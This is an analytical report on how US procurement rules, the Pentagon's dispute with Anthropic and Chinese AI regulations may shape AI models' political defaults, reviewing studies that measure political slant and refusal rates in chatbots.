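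Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one customer. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together provided about 25 percent, an average of $1.7 billion each. About 40 million customers who each spent less than $100,000 over twelve months provided 26 percent, or roughly $230 per customer. Together these small customers spend about as much as the five largest, but none of them can bargain with Anthropic, and they affect its decisions only if many of them leave.

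Anthropic's large customers could easily leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that much of its revenue has no long-term commitment behind it. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power in the future. It owes much of that whether or not customers use the computing power, so lost revenue is mostly lost profit, at least in the short run.

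### How much does the government spend?

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The table compares the full amount with one year's revenue, as if the Pentagon had paid it all in that time.

| Revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
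| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4.4% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026, annualized | $18.9 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, October 2026, annualized (Sacra's estimate) | $80 billion | 0.25% |
| OpenAI, November 2026, annualized | $50 billion | 0.4% |

The last row compares a contract of the same size with OpenAI's revenue, as reported by The Wall Street Journal. The two companies' revenue totals are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts some sales through cloud platforms in full, while OpenAI subtracts the platform's share from certain sales (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*).

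The Pentagon was never a dominant buyer of Claude by revenue. In 2025, each of the two unnamed customers spent more than twice the full value of the Pentagon's contract. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is at least $1.7 billion, so strictly enforcing those rules could cost Anthropic several times as much as losing the Pentagon's business.

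The earlier worked example implies that refusing the Pentagon in early 2026 would have cost less than changing Claude for everyone if the change drove away more than about 1.1 percent of other customers' spending. By October, that threshold had fallen to a quarter of a percent. Changing Claude for everyone would therefore not have been worthwhile if other customers noticeably disliked the change.

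The whole government spends more than this one contract, but even if federal agencies together paid Anthropic ten times as much, $2 billion a year, that would be 2.5 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October.

### What commercial customers want

Large commercial customers have far more money to bargain with. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot and is OpenAI's most important backer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run cloud platforms through which software developers and companies buy AI models. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024. Many people use models through these companies without having chosen which AI developer supplies them.

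The largest buyers of AI models negotiate their contracts in private. Anthropic did not name its two largest customers of 2025 or publish what they had asked for. A demand about Claude's values could easily have gone unnoticed, so the lack of a public dispute wouldn't show that no buyer had made such a demand.

These customers seem unlikely to make political demands, though. People rarely ask a coding tool about immigration, and Apple and Microsoft sell to people of every political persuasion. They probably care more about reliability, unnecessary refusals and price. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, three times the value of the Pentagon contract.

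A commercial customer that wants different behavior can write its own system prompt or use another model, both of which are easier than changing the shared model. GitHub Copilot lets its users choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which gives it more control over the result. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Customers who can leave this easily can credibly threaten to do so, but they have little reason to spend months negotiating over the model's values.

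The best-documented demands about values have instead come from the US government, a much smaller customer.

### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that applies to large language models bought by federal agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes its main requirements. The models must be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis, acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an "ideological dogma" that models must not favor. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find them.

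Formally, this restricts only what the government buys. But the rule on intentional judgments covers how the developer made the model as well as what the model answers. If a developer had trained a political judgment into its shared model, a system prompt for the government might suppress the judgment without removing it. To be sure of complying, the developer would have to post-train a separate model for the government or change the post-training for everyone.

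The exception allows an easier solution. A developer could put a contested judgment in a system prompt that the agency can read, giving the user ready access to it.

In December 2025 the White House's budget office issued a memo on the administration's "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies have to follow these principles when they buy language models, but the principles still had to be turned into contract terms.

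### The purchasing agency's drafts

That job fell largely to the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause for contracts that supply AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It did so outside the formal rulemaking process and gave the public two weeks to comment, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains.

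The draft followed the order closely. It barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, and again listed DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause contained no standard for distinguishing ideological content from legitimate safety measures. The government might treat a company's tests for bias against demographic groups as ideology, though some state laws increasingly require such tests. The draft also allowed the government to assess a model at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose.

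JD Supra (2026) reported that the March draft also covered AI that contractors merely used while working for the government. Suppose an engineering firm used an ordinary chatbot subscription to help write a report for an agency. The firm would need a chatbot that satisfied the clause, even if the chatbot's developer had never dealt with the government. The developer could sell such firms a special version or make the standard version satisfy the clause. With thousands of contractors on ordinary subscriptions, developers would have been tempted to change the standard version.

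GSA published a revised draft in June and received more than 75 comments. Many came from companies that sell software built around other developers' models. One of them, Palantir, told GSA that it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does, and asked the agency to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors argued that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

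These companies had an obvious interest in lighter obligations, but their argument about control was sound. A reseller can write a system prompt but can't change how the developer trained the model. If a prompt isn't enough to satisfy the government, the reseller has to ask the developer for a different model or stop offering that one. A rule for resellers can therefore put pressure on developers who never signed a government contract.

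### "Reasonable efforts"

GSA issued its clause at the end of September, with an effective date of October 19, 2026. The clause is a temporary departure from the agency's usual regulations and will apply until GSA withdraws it or adopts a permanent rule. Contracting officers could use it immediately and may add it to existing contracts.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" have mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. A contractor can presumably comply by showing that it made these efforts, even if the model sometimes gets things wrong.

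The government kept the right to test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must tell the government within seven calendar days about any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful.

One provision became stricter. The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the contractor had fixed its performance, while the final clause allows suspension "at any time".

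Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the disappearance of the unbiased AI principles, which she thought reflected how unworkable the requirement was. But according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, the executive order still applies to agencies, and contractors must still provide documents related to the principles on request.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government should test for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, thought the clause left agencies "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts had.

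### Does the clause reach the shared model?

| Provision | What it formally binds | How it could affect other customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | The model sold to the government | If the government buys the standard model, the developer has to make these efforts when it trains everyone's model |
| Testing for "unsolicited ideological content" | The model sold to the government | A developer that can't predict the tests may make its shared model more cautious |
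| Notice within seven days of changes that increase bias | Changes to the model the government uses | The developer may start measuring bias before it updates the shared model |
| Documents on the "unbiased AI principles" | The contractor's records | Probably little |
| Suspension at any time | The government's own use | Makes failing a test more costly |

None of these provisions restricts what a developer sells to anyone else. They change other customers' model only if the government uses the same one, and a developer that sells the government a separate version can make the changes to that version.

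I think the narrower scope did more to limit possible spillover than the softer wording. The final clause applies only when the government is buying AI. It doesn't cover tools that contractors use internally, unless they deliver those tools to the government or give it access, or the contracting officer decides otherwise. The engineering firm in the example above can normally keep its ordinary chatbot, and the chatbot's developer can ignore the clause. Contractors have to pass the requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

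Few other customers would mind a buyer's demand for accuracy, so a developer could apply it to everyone at little risk. The developer might also do nothing, because it can probably already point to work on making its models accurate.

The provision on unsolicited ideological content is more likely to change a model's answers. If officials keep their tests secret, as the March draft allowed, a developer can't write a filter for the exact questions. It could instead train its model to volunteer fewer opinions and less context on political subjects. If it didn't want to maintain two models, every customer would get that one, and those outside government might not notice the change. The clause gives developers a reason to change their models, but it isn't evidence that they have.

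Developers have to notify the government of changes that increase bias but not ones that reduce it, and they don't need permission for either. That could make them slightly more hesitant to release updates that officials might consider biased. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the government on an older version while releasing the new one to everyone else.

### The Pentagon's templates

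The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, a day after the GSA clause took effect. John Tenaglia, a senior procurement official, sent the armed services a memo with three attachments: a form for choosing which transparency requirements to impose, standard wording for inviting bids, and contract language. Harper reports that the memo describes compliance with the White House's principles as mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

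The Pentagon kept the phrase "Unbiased AI Principles" that GSA had largely dropped three weeks earlier. A developer selling to both may therefore have to satisfy two versions of the same policy. If it wants one model for all agencies, it will probably build it to the stricter version.

In practice, the guidance mostly requires the Pentagon to get enough information from a contractor to judge whether a model follows the principles. According to one attachment, companies close to the original developer can usually provide more than a reseller can. A developer can write documents for one customer without changing the model, but to describe the model's training convincingly, it may have to describe the shared model that the government's version was made from.

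### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic used much harsher methods in their conflict over what the military may do with Claude. The military had used Claude in its operations since 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

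The next day, February 27, Trump and Hegseth began to act against Anthropic. By March 3, they had designated it a supply chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government usually gives the label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

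The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and did not accept that a supplier should add its own limits. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon had also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. In the government's view, the dispute was about who decides how Claude may be used. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

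Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because this creates operational uncertainty. The concern is serious because "mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary, and an officer planning an operation might not know whether Anthropic would consider it a breach.

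Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for refusing a contract term. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could have bought another model. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the law required.

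The government's conduct raises doubts about how dangerous it thought Claude was. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the government wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. That alone proves little, since an organization can need time to replace software it considers risky. But the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model after the designation, which is harder to explain.

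### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that it was "illegal and baseless" and a case of "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She called the government's evidence "slim" and cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt its stated concerns. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

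The challenge to the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law.

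The two rulings leave the government with part of the power it claimed. It can keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but under Lin's ruling it cannot make those contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that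 favored the executive branch.

Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through a reseller in May and July. On September 2 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk". FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports both statements.

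### More than a buyer's power

With Hegseth's ban, a buyer that provided about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue tried to drive away other customers as well. Texas, by comparison, could keep a biology book out of its own schools but couldn't punish a school in Ohio for buying it.

Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If refusing had cost Anthropic $2 billion, the loss would have been ten times the value of the Pentagon contract and about 11 percent of the company's annualized revenue at the time, close to the large buyer's share in the worked example. The ban could also have threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power, because much of it comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all defense contractors.

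Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so the dispute did not cripple it. But Lin blocked one of the designations within weeks, and nobody knows how much business the company would have lost if contractors had been forced to obey the full ban. A smaller or slower-growing developer might have given in before a court could help.

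Anthropic may also have been less willing than most sellers to give in. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

If Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's term, its other customers might not have noticed any change. The company already had looser terms for national security work, and removing two prohibitions from one contract would have taken almost no effort. If Claude's training had also made it refuse the prohibited tasks, Anthropic could have removed those refusals in a government variant. The dispute is therefore strong evidence of the pressure a government can apply, but not of spillover to other customers.

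It may still affect what developers do. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that other companies might avoid Anthropic "for fear of becoming the administration's next target". A developer with the same fear could, without being asked, make its ordinary model less likely to annoy officials, much as textbook publishers rewrote passages before the Texas board objected to them.

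## Have American models' political defaults moved since the government set its terms?

When textbook publishers rewrote passages before Texas complained, anyone could find the changes by comparing the old and new editions. AI models can be checked in a similar way, by putting the same political questions to versions from before and after the July 2025 order against "woke AI". In such comparisons, Grok is the only well-known American model that has clearly moved to the right, and its owner, Elon Musk, is a likelier cause than the government's terms.

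The other models are harder to judge, partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure political slant.

### How do researchers measure slant?

Many studies use a questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test, in which the model rates how strongly it agrees with 62 statements on subjects from globalization to abortion. The results are easy to compare from year to year. But a model that would normally describe both sides of the abortion debate has to pick one, and few people use a chatbot that way. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticizes such tests for covering only a small part of everyday use.

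OpenAI grades open-ended answers instead. It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from an angry liberal's to an angry conservative's. Another model then checks each answer for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason to discuss the subject.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. The company gives a model two requests from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policies and one to argue for the Republicans'. A grader then checks whether the model helped equally thoroughly with both. A model can do well on this test and still favor one party when nobody has asked it to argue for either.

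*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) placed models in 20 role-played conflicts, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one, the model plays the parent of a girl who captains a sports team and is afraid to say that she thinks a situation involving gender and sports is unfair. The models took much firmer positions in these stories than when asked directly, averaging 4.5 on a five-point scale of commitment compared with 3.1. Firmer positions are easier to classify, but the positions a model takes while playing a worried parent may not reveal its default values when it answers a stranger as a chatbot.

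Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. Most of the simulated users first revealed their politics while chatting about a topic, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The others asked the question without revealing their politics.

These methods treat an answer that presents both sides and endorses neither very differently.

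| Method | How it treats such an answer |
| --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | As a failure to answer, so the researchers usually ask again |
| OpenAI's graded answers | As objective, if the coverage is fair |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | As even-handed, if both sides get the same treatment |
| Role-play | As weak commitment |
| Timoneda's conversations | As a refusal |

Anthropic reported that its Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent of political requests in 2025. Timoneda reported that a later Claude model refused to take a position in 92 percent of its answers on abortion. Claude may have changed between the two tests, but most of the gap is probably because they define refusal differently.

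OpenAI's and Anthropic's overall scores also don't show which side got the better answers when a model fell short of even-handedness. If a model went from slightly favoring the left to slightly favoring the right, its score could stay the same, so these scores are poorly suited to detecting a shift toward the administration's views.

### Where did the models stand in 2026?

*PoliticsBench* uses a scale from −100 for the most conservative values to 100 for the most liberal. Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The paper also gives a score of −22.7 for Grok without explaining the difference.)

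Khetan and Khetan gave their three AI judges a deliberately balanced answer, and it scored 15.5 on average, so zero is not really neutral on this scale. Measured from 15.5, Grok was about 23 points to the right, Meta's Llama, the furthest left, was about 23 points to the left, and Claude was only 9 points to the left. The exact distances depend on a single sample answer, so I wouldn't put much weight on them, but the seven models were probably closer to the center than their raw scores suggest.

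The Washington Post tested chatbots on about 29 topics that summer. According to The Decoder, most of them gave primarily left-leaning answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides 93 percent of the time and only the left's position on the remaining two or so topics. Grok also leaned left on many subjects, but on transgender rights it gave only the right's position, which matched Musk's public statements.

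The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

Gemini's results conflict less than they seem to, because it can lean left when a role-play forces it to decide and still present both sides when someone asks it a question. Grok's results are harder to reconcile. It was right of center in *PoliticsBench* and the Forum AI study, was often left of center in the Post's test, and scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's 2025 evaluation. These tests used different versions of Grok, and its slant seems to depend heavily on the subject.

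Timoneda's conversations, from July 2026, show that a model's answers can also depend on who is asking. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves, 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 never took a position with users who had revealed nothing, but took one in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only 3 percent of its answers to the rest. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 never took a position in 900 answers.

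A government tester who asked Claude and Gemma about abortion without first discussing politics would have found them equally neutral. Differences between the two models appear only when researchers compare conversations with different users.

### What changed after the order?

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* comes closest to a before-and-after test of several models. Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a Pew Research Center quiz, then compared the results with those researcher David Rozado published in 2024. It used Rozado's exact wording. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so at least part of the testing took place after the order.

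Brookings found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative, except for Grok. Grok moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass Test, though it still scored as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. Brookings also cites a New York Times analysis, which found that Grok's answers shifted to the right on more than half of the questions between the versions released in May and July 2025.

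Timoneda compared two later versions on abortion, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 that July. Grok 3 tended to agree with the user. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal users. With moderate conservatives it averaged 3.6, closer to the middle than Grok 3. So the newer model looks more conservative mainly because it stopped agreeing with liberals.

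An average would have hidden this, because the two versions scored 5.1 and 4.7 when refusals were counted as 5. The exact figures are uncertain, since the comparison covers only one subject and both versions took positions in fewer than half of their answers.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors on its measure of bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, the older models' worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138, so the improvement was only a few hundredths of a point.

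Anthropic's scores for political even-handedness barely changed. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent. In April 2026, after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

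Differences this small mean little. Anthropic's older models got slightly different scores when the company changed its testing software, and scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

Brookings did find a large change in how often Claude answered at all. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option on the questionnaires. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused, and when it chose, it sometimes said it was picking arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. The refusals are roughly what we would expect from a developer that wanted to avoid annoying officials without adopting their views. A study that scored only the answers a model gave would have missed this change.

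### Did the government cause any of this?

Sonnet 4.5 came out two months after the order, so the timing of Claude's new reticence is consistent with the order having influenced it. But Anthropic says it has trained its models since early 2024 to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides, and it has reported tests for political bias since February 2025. The order may have encouraged the company to go further, though nothing Anthropic has published shows that it did.

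The order is an even less likely cause of GPT-5's improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, weeks after the order, and must have done most of the training before the order was issued. GPT-5.5, tested a year after the order, still took a left-of-center position on abortion with users who had revealed nothing about themselves, which a developer working hard to satisfy the order would probably have fixed.

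News coverage has connected the companies' work on bias to the government's terms. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions the order alongside OpenAI's results and notes that it wasn't clear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign. But neither company's announcement mentions the order, and no developer appears to have said publicly that it changed its model's political answers because of government terms.

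This silence is weak evidence, because a company has little reason to admit that it gave way. TikTok's reasons came out only through a subpoena, and nobody has published similar internal documents from an AI developer.

There is direct evidence that Grok's owners have also influenced its political defaults. Timoneda notes that xAI promised in 2023 to make Grok more politically neutral after an early audit found that it leaned left. Brookings recounts that in July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead.

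The order is also a poor explanation for Grok's answer on transgender rights. Read literally, it forbids developers to build in partisan judgments, so giving only the right's position would break the rule as much as giving only the left's. Officials might still enforce it selectively.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Slightly changing the instructions made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral answers. A developer may therefore gain business by making its shared model more neutral, even if the government buys nothing.

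**Competitors.** Anthropic published its 2025 scores next to its rivals', and Meta's Llama 4 got only 66 percent for even-handedness. Such a low score is embarrassing even if no agency reads it. Competition from openly conservative chatbots was probably weak. Arya, made by the social media company Gab, gave conservative answers to almost everything, but its answers to 42.5 percent of the questions varied when Brookings repeated them. Truth Social's chatbot, which relies on the search company Perplexity, cited mostly conservative sources but still scored as left-leaning.

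One rough check is to compare American models with models from companies that don't sell to the American government. In *PoliticsBench*, Claude, Gemini and GPT averaged 27, while three Chinese models averaged 30. If the government's terms had pushed the American models far to the right, we might expect a larger gap. But without comparable scores from before the order, we can't tell whether the gap has grown.

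The evidence so far indicates that Grok moved to the right, mainly because its owner wanted it to. By summer 2026, researchers had found no large rightward move in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The tests can't rule out a small move, or a change from taking sides to saying less, and they can't show that the government caused either. They also came too early to measure any effect of the purchasing agency's October clause.

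### A study that could settle it

A better study would ask the same companies' models the same questions before and after each new rule. It is mostly too late to do this for the 2025 order because developers retire old models. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because the February conversations had been saved before Grok 3 became unavailable.

Open-weight models are an exception, since people who have downloaded them can keep running them. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, before the order, and Gemma 4 afterwards, so a researcher could still compare the two. Most agencies buy other products, but the comparison could show whether Google's general approach to political questions had changed.

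The questions should resemble what people actually ask, and the simulated users should have different politics. Graders should record which side an answer favors, whether it takes a position, and what it leaves out. The study should also include political subjects the order doesn't mention, such as Catalan independence, which would serve the same purpose as the random word lists in the textbook study. If the government's terms matter, answers about diversity programs should change more than answers about Catalan independence.

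Developers that don't sell to the government would serve as the comparison group. Suppose that before a rule, 30 percent of answers from both groups' models gave only the left's position. Afterwards, the share falls by 8 percentage points, to 22 percent, for companies that sell to the government and by 3 points, to 27 percent, for those that don't. The rule would then account for at most about 5 points of the sellers' drop. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a researcher would need roughly 2,500 independent answers from each group both before and after the rule, so a test with 29 topics is much too small.

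This comparison has weaknesses too. Companies without government contracts may copy their rivals, which would cause the same underestimate as in the studies of gun laws. Chinese developers have to satisfy their own government. The best comparison would be with American companies that serve similar customers and have no federal business, but there may be very few.

The researcher would also need to put the same questions to the public and government versions. If the rule reduced one-sided answers by 10 percentage points in the government version and 2 in the public one, the spillover ratio would be 0.2. If the government bought the standard model, there would be no second version to compare, and the researcher would have to rely on the timing of any change and on comparisons with the other companies.

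Outsiders generally can't test the government versions, but the government can, and it could publish the results. The notices that contractors must send would be less useful, because a developer that quietly adjusted its model to please officials would probably not count the change as an increase in bias. Researchers would have to find such a change themselves, by saving the answers of today's models before developers retire those models.

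## Do Chinese models carry their home market's censorship abroad?

Anyone can download and question Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models or Moonshot AI's Kimi, whereas outsiders can't question the versions of American models that government agencies use. These Chinese models are the closest existing test of whether one market can set default values for everyone. Their developers have to satisfy the Chinese government before they can serve the public at home, the government has written down much of what it wants, and people worldwide use the same downloadable models.

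A company in Brazil that downloads Qwen gets whatever Alibaba trained into the model, but not the filters Alibaba runs on its own servers. Whether censorship reaches users abroad therefore depends partly on where developers put it.

### What the Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. Their services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image". A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.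 Regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections, and some violations can lead to prosecution. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a study by the Central European research institute CEIAS.

The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, found no provision in them about publishing a model's weights. Under the measures as written, a Chinese developer could therefore run a censored chatbot at home and release an uncensored model for foreigners.

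The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025, turns the general principles into tests. This national standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to disclosing trade secrets, and sets pass marks for a model's answers.

| What the test covers | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn for a manual check | Pass mark |
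| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it. A developer can't meet the threshold by adding a filter, so it has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and the effects of that training remain when someone downloads the model.

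A developer also cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political. The model must give acceptable answers to questions on a range of subjects, including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs".

The question banks have to include every language the service supports, but the standard sets no minimum share for each. If 5 percent of the questions were in English, a model could fail all of them and still reach 90 percent, as long as it failed no more than about 5 percent of the Chinese questions. This gives developers who want to sell abroad some room to be less strict in English.

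It is unclear how firmly China enforces all this. The standard's American translators doubted that its stricter parts could be enforced, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division helped draft it, so some of it may describe what they were already doing.

### Filters stay behind, training travels

Researchers have found censorship both in the hosted services and in the models themselves. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model to comment on 646 sensitive topics through the company's interface in early 2025. For some topics, the interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Someone who runs R1 on their own computer would not get that message, because it comes from DeepSeek's service.

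A low rate of cooperation can also have causes other than censorship. To separate these, *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how 19 models handle requests that could serve propaganda campaigns, compared harmless political claims with claims critical of China. Ten of the models cooperated about equally with both. Political censorship explained part of the low cooperation from two Chinese companies' models, and some of the blocking happened at the provider, not in the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the claims critical of China (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent).

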